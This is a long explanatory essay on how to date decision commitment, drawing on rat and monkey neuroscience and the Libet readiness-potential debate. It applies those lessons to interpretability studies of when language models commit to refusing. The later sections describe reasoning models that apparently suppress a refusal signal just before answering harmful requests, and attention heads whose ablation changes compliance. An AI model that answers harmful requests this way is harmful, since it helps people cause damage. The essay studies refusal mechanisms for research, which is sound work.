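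But late evidence can't explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people also changed their minds when no further evidence followed their first choice. Most of these changes came after unusually slow first responses, which suggests a different mechanism. The start of a movement can therefore show that someone has made a first choice, but not that they have committed to a final answer.

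### A shift in the rat brain

Finding out when an animal commits on a single trial requires a signal from inside the brain. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for one in rats. A rat kept its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds while loudspeakers on its left and right played randomly timed clicks. The clicks continued for 0.2 to 1 second and averaged 40 per second across both speakers. The expected ratio of clicks between the two sides ranged from 39 to 1 on the easiest trials to 26 to 14 on the hardest. The rat then turned to one side and received water if more clicks had come from there.

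This task has two advantages for studying commitment. The rat can't respond until the waiting period ends, so it may decide well before it moves. And because the clicks are brief, researchers can compare how neural activity changes when a click arrives with how it changes between clicks.

Luo and colleagues recorded from 12 rats with probes that picked up an average of 318 neurons at once, in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. In a typical session, about a tenth of the neurons distinguished left from right choices reliably enough for the analysis. A neural network then summarised their joint activity as a point z with a small number of coordinates, and learned how that point moves:

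$$\dot{z} = F(z,u) + \eta$$

Here u stands for the clicks and η for noise. F(z, 0) is the autonomous part of the movement, which occurs even without a click. F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the input-driven part, the extra movement that a click causes. The network learned F from the neurons' firing and the click times. It did not use the rat's choice and had no built-in bound.

Two coordinates were enough to describe the data well. At first the clicks drove most of the movement, pushing the point one way or the other along what Luo and colleagues call the evidence accumulation axis. Later the autonomous part drove most of it, and the point turned in a largely perpendicular direction, along the decision commitment axis. By then the clicks had much less effect.

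Earlier theories also described commitment as a change in the dynamics, but most put accumulation and commitment on a single line, with a stable state at each end. Luo and colleagues fitted a version of their model that could represent only three of these earlier theories, one of which allowed curved paths. In 27 sessions, the unrestricted model consistently described the neurons' activity better.

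### Dating commitment on single trials

The turn looked like the moment when a drift-diffusion process reaches its bound, so Luo and colleagues built a simpler model around that idea. A single total z adds up clicks and noise until it reaches +B or −B, where it stays. What they added is a sudden change in how each neuron's firing depends on z. For neuron n, the firing rate is

$$\lambda_n = h\left(w_n z + b_n\right), \qquad w_n = \begin{cases} w_n^{\text{acc}} & \text{before the bound} \\ w_n^{\text{com}} & \text{at the bound} \end{cases}$$

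where $b_n$ covers influences unrelated to the choice and h keeps the rate positive.

In an invented example with two neurons and a bound of 10, the first neuron has a weight of 0.5 during accumulation and 0 after commitment, and the second has the reverse. As z climbs from 0 to 9, its contribution to the first neuron rises from 0 to 4.5 and its contribution to the second stays at 0. When z reaches the bound, the first contribution drops to 0 and the second jumps to 5. On a graph with one axis per neuron, activity moves along the first axis and then switches to the second. A simultaneous switch across many neurons is much easier to time than the moment when one slowly rising signal passes a threshold.

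Luo and colleagues fitted the model to the firing and the choices in each session. For every 10 ms step, they then calculated the probability that z was already at a bound, given the clicks, the firing and the choice on that trial. They estimated the moment of commitment as the time when this probability exceeded 0.8, and detected such a moment in 34.7% of trials.

The estimated moments of commitment varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, and some came a second or more before the movement. According to the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, the shift itself takes a few tens of milliseconds.

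If the shift marks commitment, only the clicks before it should affect the choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on trials in which clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the estimated moment of the shift, which left 9,397 of 55,057 trials (17%). They aligned these trials to that moment and computed the evidence kernel, which measures how much clicks at each time influenced the choice. Clicks influenced the choice until the estimated moment, when their weight fell abruptly to zero.

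The drop disappears if the same kind of analysis lines trials up by the start of the clicks, because rats commit at different times. Suppose that every click has weight k until commitment and none afterwards. If $T_c$ is the time of commitment, the average kernel is roughly

$$\bar{k}(t) = k\,\Pr\left(T_c > t\right)$$

If three trials commit at 200, 400 and 600 ms, the average weight is k until 200 ms, two thirds of k until 400 ms, one third of k until 600 ms, and zero after that. Over thousands of trials, these steps merge into a smooth slope, even though the weight drops abruptly in each trial. A gradually falling kernel, like the one Kiani and colleagues found in monkeys, is therefore compatible with sudden commitments.

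Averaging can also make abrupt changes in neural activity look gradual. The average paths for left and right choices curved smoothly, but Luo and colleagues' model reproduced these curves by averaging paths that each turned sharply at a different time. The model also accounted for a long-running disagreement about whether single neurons ramp up gradually or jump during a decision. Neurons with similar weights before and after the bound appear to ramp, while those with much larger weights after it appear to jump.

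### The undetected trials and the model's assumptions

Luo and colleagues found no moment of commitment in nearly two thirds of trials. In some of these the clicks may have ended before the rat committed, especially when they lasted only 0.2 seconds. In others the rat may have committed without the recorded neurons showing it clearly enough to pass the 0.8 threshold. The data don't show how many trials belong to each group.

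Rats were less accurate on trials where no commitment was detected, and these trials were more common when the evidence was weak. Both patterns would be expected if the accumulator hadn't reached its bound. But when Luo and colleagues simulated trials from the fitted model and applied the same detection procedure, they detected commitment more often than in the real data. The model may therefore overstate how often rats commit, or how clearly commitment appears in their neural activity.

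The lower accuracy may also have another cause. In Luo and colleagues' model, if z hasn't reached a bound by the end of a trial, the animal chooses the side that z favours. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* uses the same rule for monkeys. Castiñeiras de Saa, Valente and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Commitment with Incomplete Evidence*, tested that rule in six rats judging which side a sound was louder on. Some sounds lasted only 15 ms, yet the rats did much better than chance. In the model that fitted best, accumulation continued for a while after the sound stopped, and a rat whose total still hadn't reached a bound chose at random.

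If Luo and colleagues' rats did the same, some of their errors on undetected trials were guesses rather than errors caused by noise outweighing the clicks. The fitted model would also have accounted for those guesses incorrectly, because it assumes that a right turn means the total was positive.

Because the clicks were random, an ordinary kernel measures their causal effect on the choice. But the main test aligns trials to the estimated moment of commitment, which depends partly on the clicks and the choice, and this can reintroduce a bias. Suppose a rat turns right although the later clicks favoured left. The model can explain this by placing commitment before those clicks. Such trials would make clicks after the estimated moment agree with the choice less often, which lowers their measured weight even if they had some influence.

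This bias is probably not the whole explanation. Estimates that used the neurons' firing were far more precise than those that used only the clicks and the choice, so the firing must have supplied much of the information about timing. The first analysis, which did not use the choices, also found that clicks lost most of their effect on neural activity. Estimating the moment from firing alone would still be a cleaner test. It would be even better to detect the shift as it happens and then play extra clicks to the other side.

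Such an experiment could also test a wider range of perturbations. The existing test covers only ordinary variation in the clicks, for commitments that came neither very early nor very late in the stimulus, so it doesn't show that the choice had become irreversible. Carlos Brody, who led the research, told the Simons Foundation that changing a mind would mean returning the brain to its earlier, receptive state, and he wants to study how that happens.

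The model also fit some sessions better than others. To analyze how individual neurons behave around commitment, Luo and colleagues used only the 65 of 115 sessions in which the model improved the description of average firing and gave reliable weights.

Recordings from monkeys show a similar change. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022), Thura, Cabana and colleagues recorded 736 neurons while two monkeys guessed which of two circles would end up with more tokens. One component of the activity closely followed the evidence until commitment and afterwards reflected only which circle the monkey had chosen. However, Thura and colleagues assumed, based on their earlier studies, that commitment came 280 ms before each movement. They didn't estimate its timing from the neurons, so the result can't independently confirm when the monkeys committed.

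They also explain the choices with a different model, urgency gating. In this model, the monkey multiplies its current evidence by an urgency signal that grows with time and commits when the product reaches a threshold, rather than adding up evidence over a long period. According to *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, this is close to an accumulator with a fast leak and a falling bound. Commitment at a threshold therefore doesn't require the near-perfect memory for evidence that the basic drift-diffusion model assumes.

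### Silencing an area that predicts choices

A neural signal can track a decision closely even if the animal doesn't need that signal to decide. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the monkey's parietal cortex, had long seemed a likely place for evidence to accumulate. Kiani and colleagues recorded from 51 LIP neurons and found that their firing began to reflect the evidence about 200 ms after the dots started to move. On short trials, the monkey tended to respond later when the firing reached a set level later.

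Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need LIP to judge motion. In recordings made during a task with moving stimuli, LIP activity looked like accumulating evidence, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. Temporarily silencing LIP left those choices largely intact. Silencing the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion but predicted choices only weakly, badly impaired the monkeys' performance.

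A probe trained on LIP activity would therefore have predicted the choice well, even though the monkeys did not need LIP to make it. Foo and Lee found a similar mismatch in an early layer of an audio model.

Katz and colleagues' result shows that monkeys can judge motion without the silenced part of LIP, but it doesn't prove that this part contributes nothing when it is working. As in the two-channel network, other areas may carry the same signal and be sufficient without it. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* warns that null results are likely whenever an experiment disturbs only some of the neurons involved. In its example, a weak electric current in MT can activate a few hundred neurons that prefer the same direction. This biases a monkey's choices when the motion is hard to judge, but has little effect when it is easy. An experimenter who used only easy stimuli would have wrongly concluded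 that these neurons don't matter.

Luo and colleagues have better evidence that the regions they recorded from matter. Earlier inactivation experiments had shown that rats need two of them for the click task, and Luo and colleagues confirmed a third by silencing it with a drug in three rats. But silencing a region for a whole session shows only that the rat needs it at some point in the task. Commitment might happen elsewhere and cause the shift in these regions. In newer experiments with eight probes at once, the team is seeing a similar shift in every region it records from, which makes it harder to tell where commitment begins. To test whether the shift commits the rat, an experimenter would have to push the activity back to its earlier state and see whether the clicks affect the rat's choice again.

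## Why the readiness potential does not date a decision

The readiness potential is a slow drift towards negative voltage over the brain's motor areas that begins up to a second or more before a person makes a spontaneous movement. Kornhuber and Deecke discovered it in 1965. It appears when researchers record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), line up many recordings at the start of the movement and average them. Many scientists later took the start of the drift for the moment at which the brain decides to move. Researchers who study refusals can make the same mistake if they treat the earliest sign of a refusal as the time of the decision.

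### Libet's experiment

The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are aware of intending to move by the time the readiness potential begins. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports data from five students who watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. The students waited for one full turn and then flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

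On average, the students reported feeling the urge about 200 ms before the muscle became active. To check the method, the experimenters gave them a faint pulse on the hand at unpredictable times and asked them to time it the same way. The students placed the pulse about 50 ms too early, so the urge may have come closer to 150 ms before the movement.

A single EEG recording was too noisy to use, so Libet and colleagues averaged the recordings from each series of 40 movements. In most series without any planning, the readiness potential began about 550 ms before the movement, or roughly 350 ms before the reported urge to move. When the students remembered planning some of their movements, it began about a second before the movement.

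The well-known argument from these results has four steps:

1. Brain activity builds up from about 550 ms before a spontaneous movement.
2. People become aware of wanting to move only about 200 ms before it.
3. The start of the build-up is the brain's decision to move.
4. The brain therefore decides before the person is aware of deciding.

The times in steps 1 and 2 are measurements, although the second relies on memory and introspection. Step 3 is an interpretation. Libet and colleagues worded it cautiously, writing that the brain decides to initiate the movement or at least to prepare for it. If the build-up is only preparation that may not lead to a movement, step 4 doesn't follow.

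The students reported that they sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. The analysis included only the movement that eventually followed, so the experiment couldn't show how often a similar build-up occurs without a movement.

### An accumulator fed with noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another origin for the build-up. Libet's task gives people no evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain still uses its ordinary decision mechanism, an accumulator with a threshold, but that random fluctuations largely determine when the total gets there. Their model is a leaky accumulator with one bound. In each short time step Δt, the total x changes by

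$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

I is a constant push towards moving, which later papers call the imperative. It represents the participant's knowledge that the experimenter expects a movement before too long. k is the leak, ξ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and c = 0.1 sets the size of the noise. The brain commits to moving when x first reaches a threshold β.

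The best fit had I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of β = 0.298, with time in seconds. Without noise, x would level off where the push and the leak balance, at I/k = 0.22, and would never reach the threshold. Once x has settled, noise makes it vary around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1, if we ignore the threshold. The threshold is only about 0.8 standard deviations above that level, so x will probably cross it before long, but the exact time depends on the noise.

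Schurger and colleagues had 16 people perform Libet's task and set the model's three parameters to match how long the participants waited before moving. They then ran simulations with those parameters, lined up the runs at the moment each crossed the threshold, and averaged the activity before that moment. After a change of sign and scale, the resulting curve closely matched the average readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the button press (r² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). This comparison used 14 participants because the other two showed no readiness potential. Schurger and colleagues attribute the signal in the last 150 ms to carrying out the movement.

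In this model, the total drifts up and down throughout each trial. The average curve rises because it includes only stretches that ended in a crossing, so nothing special happens when the rise begins.

If the model is right, activity should sometimes come close to the threshold when nobody is about to move. To test this, Schurger and colleagues played clicks at random times and told participants to press the button as fast as possible after each one. Responses should be faster when x was already high at the click, because x had less far to rise to the threshold. Fast responses should therefore follow a negative drift that began before the click, which participants could not have predicted.

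The results from 13 participants matched this prediction. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Fast responses were not concentrated late in the trials, so a readiness that grew as people waited doesn't explain the difference. The analysis excluded trials in which participants said "coincidence" to report that the click came just as they were about to move.

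The experiment is good evidence that activity before an unexpected signal affects how fast people respond to it, but less direct evidence about what triggers spontaneous movements. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the readiness potential comes from random fluctuations.

### A rise with no starting point

Lining up recordings at an outcome can produce a build-up even in a much simpler process. Take a quantity that keeps nine tenths of its value at each step and adds some noise:

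$$X_{t+1} = 0.9\,X_t + \sqrt{0.19}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Each ε is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise of this size keeps the variance of X at 1, since 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. The process is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every step.

Readings that are τ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^{\tau}$. For two normally distributed quantities with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected value of one, given the other, is the correlation times the other's value. If we select the moments when X equals 2 and look back, the average is therefore

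$$E\left[X_{t-\tau}\mid X_t = 2\right] = 2\times 0.9^{\tau}$$

| Steps before the reading of 2 | Average value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.03 |

Plotted against time, these averages form a curve that has no onset, even though it looks like a preparation that speeds up. The curve gets closer to 0 the further back we go, but never reaches it.

A researcher could still find an "onset" by looking for the earliest step at which the average is clearly above 0, say by two standard errors. This would typically be about 15 steps before the reading of 2 with 25 recordings, about 21 steps before with 100, and about 43 steps before with 10,000. The process is the same in each case, so the onset moves earlier only because there is more data.

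The formula selects moments by their value, but the accumulator model selects only the first time the value crosses a threshold. Every earlier reading must therefore have been below the threshold, which lowers the average before the crossing. The accumulator also starts each trial at 0, below its resting level. For both reasons, the model's exact curve differs from the formula's, and Schurger and colleagues used simulation to obtain it.

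A large average rise before an outcome can be almost useless for predicting that outcome. Ten steps before X reads 2, its average is 0.70. But ten steps after X reads 0.70, its average is only 0.24, and the chance that X is then above 2 is 3.0%, hardly more than the 2.3% at a randomly chosen moment.

Libet and colleagues had anticipated an explanation based on a random walk to a threshold. They replied that the random process would still have to start changing in some consistent way at the onset of the averaged potential, so the brain would still initiate the movement before the person was aware of it. The stationary process is a counterexample, because its average rises although the process never changes.

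### Early and late decisions

*What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two accounts of when the brain decides. According to the early-decision account, the brain decides when the readiness potential begins and then plans and prepares the movement. According to the late-decision account, the brain decides when activity crosses a threshold, around 150 ms before the movement, and most of the readiness potential reflects what happened before the crossing. If the late-decision account is correct, the people in Libet's experiment timed their decisions fairly accurately.

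The early account depends on three assumptions: that the potential follows the decision, that a real process of that shape occurs before each movement, and that the potential's onset marks the start of that process. An averaged curve can't establish any of them. In a single recording, the noise is about ten times as strong as the potential, and attempts to predict movements from single recordings in real time have been only modestly better than chance.

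*What Is the Readiness Potential?* favours the late account, partly because it is simpler. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, think many summaries overstate the evidence for it. Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that supposedly drive x towards the threshold; researchers have inferred them from averaged brain signals and waiting times.

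Bogler and colleagues also show that a model without these fluctuations can produce similar results. In a linear ballistic accumulator, the total moves in a straight line. The model draws a random starting point and slope at the beginning of each trial and adds no noise afterwards, so these two numbers determine when the movement occurs. The model produces a realistic spread of waiting times and, when trials are averaged backwards from the movement, a curve like the readiness potential. It also predicts the result with the clicks, because the total has less distance left to the threshold if it is higher when the click comes.

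Their other criticism concerns the role of noise in the original model. In 10,000 simulated trials with the 2012 parameters, by the time x crossed the threshold, the constant push had contributed an average of 0.7 and the noise about 0. The threshold is only 0.298, so the leak must have removed about 0.4. Noise explains why some trials take longer than others, but the push supplies most of the input.

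In 52.7% of the simulated trials, x crossed the threshold within 5 seconds, when the average was still approaching its resting level. So the model also doesn't match Schurger and colleagues' description, in which x first settles near the threshold and then stays there until a chance fluctuation carries it across. When Bogler and colleagues removed the push and lowered the threshold to compensate, the averaged curve still looked like a readiness potential, but the waiting times no longer matched those of real people. The shape of the potential is therefore weak evidence for which model is right.

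It is also unclear which part of the accumulator model the readiness potential corresponds to. The 2012 paper matched the potential to the accumulator's running total. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, gave the accumulator noise that changes slowly, as noise in the brain does, and found that the accumulator's average input fitted the potential very well.

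These objections weaken the case for the late account, but they don't support step 3 of Libet's argument, because neither the ballistic model nor the noisy accumulator places the decision at the onset of the averaged potential. The ballistic model fixes the time of a movement at the start of the trial, and participants in the 2012 experiment typically waited 5 to 20 seconds. If that model is right, the brain may well settle when to move before the person is aware of it, as Libet thought, but it does so long before the potential begins. In the noisy accumulator, the crossing comes long after the potential begins.

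Some evidence does point to a consistent process before spontaneous actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waited for a pattern of dots to start moving, which could take up to a minute. They earned two pence for a correct response, or could earn one penny by skipping the wait at any time. In other blocks, a change of colour signalled when to skip. The EEG varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this drop in variability was larger when participants chose the time themselves.

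The leaky accumulator could reproduce the larger drop in variability only if its noise also shrank before the action, so the original model is at least incomplete. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* argues that a fall in variability before an event is no better proof of preparation than a drift in the average. That is fair, but the noise explanation now needs the extra assumption that the noise shrinks.

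### Choices with consequences

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen participants saw pairs of non-profit organisations. In deliberate trials, they chose which one should receive a $1,000 donation. In arbitrary trials, both organisations received $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

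Participants took 2.3 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 1.0 second over arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the organisations 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but no significant one before the deliberate choices.

The strength of the evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate choices depends on the analysis. Maoz and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect being present or absent. Values below about one third count as moderate evidence of absence. Their original analysis gave inconclusive values of 0.47 for hard deliberate choices and 0.97 for easy ones. When they measured the voltage relative to its level shortly before the movement, the combined value fell to 0.33. The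 slope of the voltage over the last second, which doesn't depend on that reference level, gave 0.09 and 0.31. But 5 of the 18 participants still had a significant slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

The readiness potential was at least much weaker when the choice mattered. This fits the late account, in which random fluctuations have the most influence when there are no reasons to choose either option. It also means people can decide with little or no readiness potential, so the potential can't be a general sign that the brain has decided.

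### The point of no return

In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues also studied the timing of a decision, by testing how late a person can still cancel a movement. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment, participants could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they wanted, starting about two seconds after a green light came on. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained a classifier on the EEG from this phase, so that a computer could detect a readiness potential as it happened and switch on the red light in response.

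Participants could often cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, but not if the red light came less than about 200 ms before the movement. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, this point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to identify in a single trial.

In the terms used earlier for neural networks, this experiment measures commitment relative to a perturbation class that contains only stop signals. If the potential begins 550 ms before the movement, as in Libet's experiment, a person can still cancel the movement for roughly 350 ms after the potential begins. The onset of the potential therefore doesn't mark commitment, at least relative to stop signals.

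The 200 ms estimate depends on how the movement is interrupted. The brain needs time to process a red light and stop the foot, so a more direct intervention might still stop the movement later. According to *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett used a different method and put the point of no return at about 130 ms before the movement.

Someone who cancels a movement may have already decided to make it and then changed their mind. *Predict or classify* models this change of mind as a random switch, separate from the decision process, that can stop an intended movement. The stop-signal experiment therefore shows how long the movement remained reversible, but not whether the early or late account is correct.

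### How to misdate a refusal

The errors in reading the readiness potential can also occur in studies of refusal, whether researchers look across layers or across tokens.

Researchers align on the outcome when they start from refusals and look backwards. Suppose a probe's score fluctuates like the stationary process above while a reasoning model writes its chain of thought, and the model starts to refuse when the score reaches 2. If we line up the chains of thought at that point, the average score will rise over the preceding 20 tokens or so. This rise would not show that the model began moving towards refusal 20 tokens earlier.

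Averaging over cases can make abrupt changes look gradual, as it did for commitment in Luo and colleagues' rats. If the refusal margins for five prompts jump from −5 to +5 at layers 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 respectively, the average margin is −3 at layer 10, −1 at layer 12, +1 at layer 14, +3 at layer 16 and +5 at layer 18. This looks like a slow build-up across nine layers, although each prompt's margin changes in a single layer.

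A precursor looks more decisive than it is when researchers leave out cases where it occurs without the outcome. Suppose that 90 of 100 chains of thought that end in refusal mention a safety policy early on, as do 270 of 900 chains that end in compliance. Only 90 of the 360 chains with a mention, or 25%, end in refusal, compared with 10% of all chains. A researcher who looked only at the refusals would see a mention in 90% of them and might conclude that it marks the decision. Howard and colleagues' logit-lens test had this problem because it covered only refusals.

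Treating the first detectable difference as an onset is also a mistake. Sarvam-30B's states already differed slightly at layer 4 between prompts it refused and prompts it complied with. With enough prompts, researchers could probably detect a difference at the first layer, because prompts that a model refuses tend to contain different words from those it answers. The layer where the difference first becomes statistically significant depends partly on the number of prompts and the sensitivity of the probe, and the model may not do anything new there.

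### Chance in a brain and in a language model

A brain's activity fluctuates even when the person's surroundings stay the same. A forward pass is deterministic, so it has no counterpart to the noise that may explain the readiness potential. If a model's states for refused and answered prompts differ at layer 5, the difference must come from the prompts.

An early difference across layers is therefore not just an artifact of averaging. It may well help cause the refusal, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to refusing.

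Generated text is more like Libet's experiment, because sampling adds randomness at every token. Randomly sampled words can keep influencing a chain of thought, much as a fluctuation persists in a leaky accumulator. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge until one ends in a refusal and the other in an answer.

Researchers can see every random draw in a language model. They can also return to any token in a chain of thought and sample many continuations from there, including those that don't end in a refusal. Libet couldn't return a student's brain to its state half a second before a movement and see how often the student would move again.

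## Commitment across the generated text

When a model writes out its reasoning, token position serves as a measure of time. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the reply ends in a refusal, given the prompt and the first t generated tokens. Researchers can estimate it from sampled continuations. It satisfies

$$p_t = \sum_v \Pr(v \mid t)\; p_{t+1}(v)$$

where Pr(v | t) is the probability that the model draws token v next, and $p_{t+1}(v)$ is the probability of a refusal after it has drawn v. The current probability is therefore the average of the values that could follow it. Suppose that p is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to write either of two sentences. If one of them raises p to 0.9, the other must lower it to 0.1. At a token that the model was certain to write, p can't change at all.

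Sampling new continuations perturbs only the random draws. If p stays close to 0 or 1 from some token onwards, the outcome is committed relative to this class of perturbations, but a change to the text or the internal states might still reverse it.

### Fixing the chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues used this kind of sampling to test whether reasoning affects refusals in four open models. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation, or training on a larger model's text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and taught it to reason about safety policies. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

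If the reasoning made no difference, answers that follow the same chain of thought should vary about as much as answers that follow different ones. They varied less in all four models:

| Model | Standard deviation over all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation over answers to one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
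| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. If every answer had an independent 10% chance of full compliance, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five. The averages for the first three models therefore probably overstate the effect of reasoning. Sample size can't explain the fifteen-fold drop in gpt-oss-20b or the results on some individual prompts. For one prompt, the Llama-based DeepSeek model gave ten answers to each of five chains of thought. All ten answers were refusals for three of the chains and full compliance for the other two.

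On such prompts, the refusal is fixed by the end of the reasoning, in the sense that sampling new answers from that point doesn't change it. Consistent refusal is weaker evidence that the prompt settled the outcome before the reasoning began, because the model might reach the same conclusion each time by reasoning. gpt-oss-20b refuses so consistently that these two possibilities can't be distinguished on most of its prompts.

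### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome became fixed. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts on which different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a chain and sampled ten completions, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start in the Llama-based DeepSeek model, often after a single sentence, but fell gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20b.

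Small differences in the opening sentence could greatly change whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, all 15 continuations were refusals when the opening mentioned that someone was asking the model for this information. A close paraphrase that left out the person asking led to an average compliance score of 0.98. With the same two openings, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model scored 0.13 and 1.00. Both models learned from the same teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up the association between mentioning a requester and refusing from it, but nobody tested DeepSeek-R1.

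On these prompts, whether the model refuses or complies depends largely on chance, because the runs differ only in the tokens sampled after the prompt. The opening sentence determines the outcome in these cases with no apparent deliberation, much as fixing the first words of a reply did for Olmo-3-7B.

The experimenters picked these prompts because the reasoning mattered a lot, so the results don't show how often an opening sentence determines a refusal. The contrast between the two models might come from distillation, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest, but the models also differ in size and architecture.

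### The refusal cliff

A probe can give very different results on the same kind of reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on final-layer states to distinguish refusals from normal replies, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several models that often answer harmful requests, including the two DeepSeek models above, the refusal score rose and then levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, most of which belong to the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refused more reliably, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

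They interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. If so, the intention was detectable through most of the reasoning, but the model was never committed to it. For the prompts that the model eventually answered, the probe predicted the wrong outcome until just before the answer.

The probe may have been detecting harmfulness rather than refusal. Its 256 training examples paired refusals of harmful requests with replies from ordinary conversations, so a probe for harmfulness would have classified them just as well. Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and a model could represent harm throughout its reasoning without ever becoming more likely to refuse.

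Recognition of harm can come early. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, studied unsafe medical requests to Gemma-3-27B. They used a second model to translate the internal state at each token into plain language, and a language model to judge the translations. Signs of concern about safety appeared while Gemma was still processing the request. This result concerns how readily harm can be read from Gemma's internal state, and the translations may partly reflect the translating model's own knowledge rather than the contents of that state.

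The cliff's position is another reason to doubt that the outcome changes there. Once a model has begun the closing marker, the rest of the marker is nearly certain, so the probability of refusal can hardly change while the model writes it. The internal state changes a great deal at those tokens, but continuations sampled just before and just after them should end in refusal about equally often. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts on which compliance was almost certain after the first sentence. In such cases, the probe's score may stay high long after refusal has become unlikely.

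Yin and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head moved the probe's score at the closing marker, and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered it. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%, compared with 19% to 38% for the two unmodified DeepSeek models on the same two test sets. The heads therefore help cause compliance. But the edit scales their output across the whole sequence, so it doesn't show that they act only at the end of the reasoning.

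### When the preferred answer stops changing

Zhang and colleagues measured a model's preference between two answers without training a probe. Their experiments concern arithmetic, not refusal. In most of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to determine whether the sum of four numbers is even. It wrote three lines of sums, a line with the word "even" or "odd", and then a line such as "Verdict: yes".

At each token, they calculated how likely the model would be to write each verdict line immediately. For a line y made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the score after t tokens of the reply is

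$$S_t(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr\left(y_i \mid \text{text up to } t,\; y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\right)$$

If several wordings count as the same answer, their probabilities are added before taking the logarithm. The log-odds between the answers are then

$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

The stabilisation time is the earliest token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ never changes sign. The lead is the number of tokens from the stabilisation time until a parser can find the answer in the text.

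Suppose δ takes the values −3, −2.5, +1, +2.5, +1.5 and +4 at the first six tokens, and the word "yes" appears at the seventh. The preference stabilises at the fourth token, so the lead is three tokens. The later dip to +1.5 doesn't matter, because δ stays positive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the main experiment and then a stricter replication, in which they checked that every reply fitted the required format before they scored any of them:

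| Task | Runs | Mean lead, main experiment | Mean lead, stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| The same, with different wording | 96 | 19.7 tokens | 4.7 tokens |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 17.2 tokens | 4.2 tokens |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 64 | 31.1 tokens | 13.7 tokens |

A few long leads raise the averages for the even-or-odd tasks, where the median lead in the main experiment was only 9 or 10 tokens. A human reader would also see the answer before the parser detects it, because the line above the verdict already contains "even" or "odd". A lead of four tokens may mean only that the preference became stable around when the model wrote that word.

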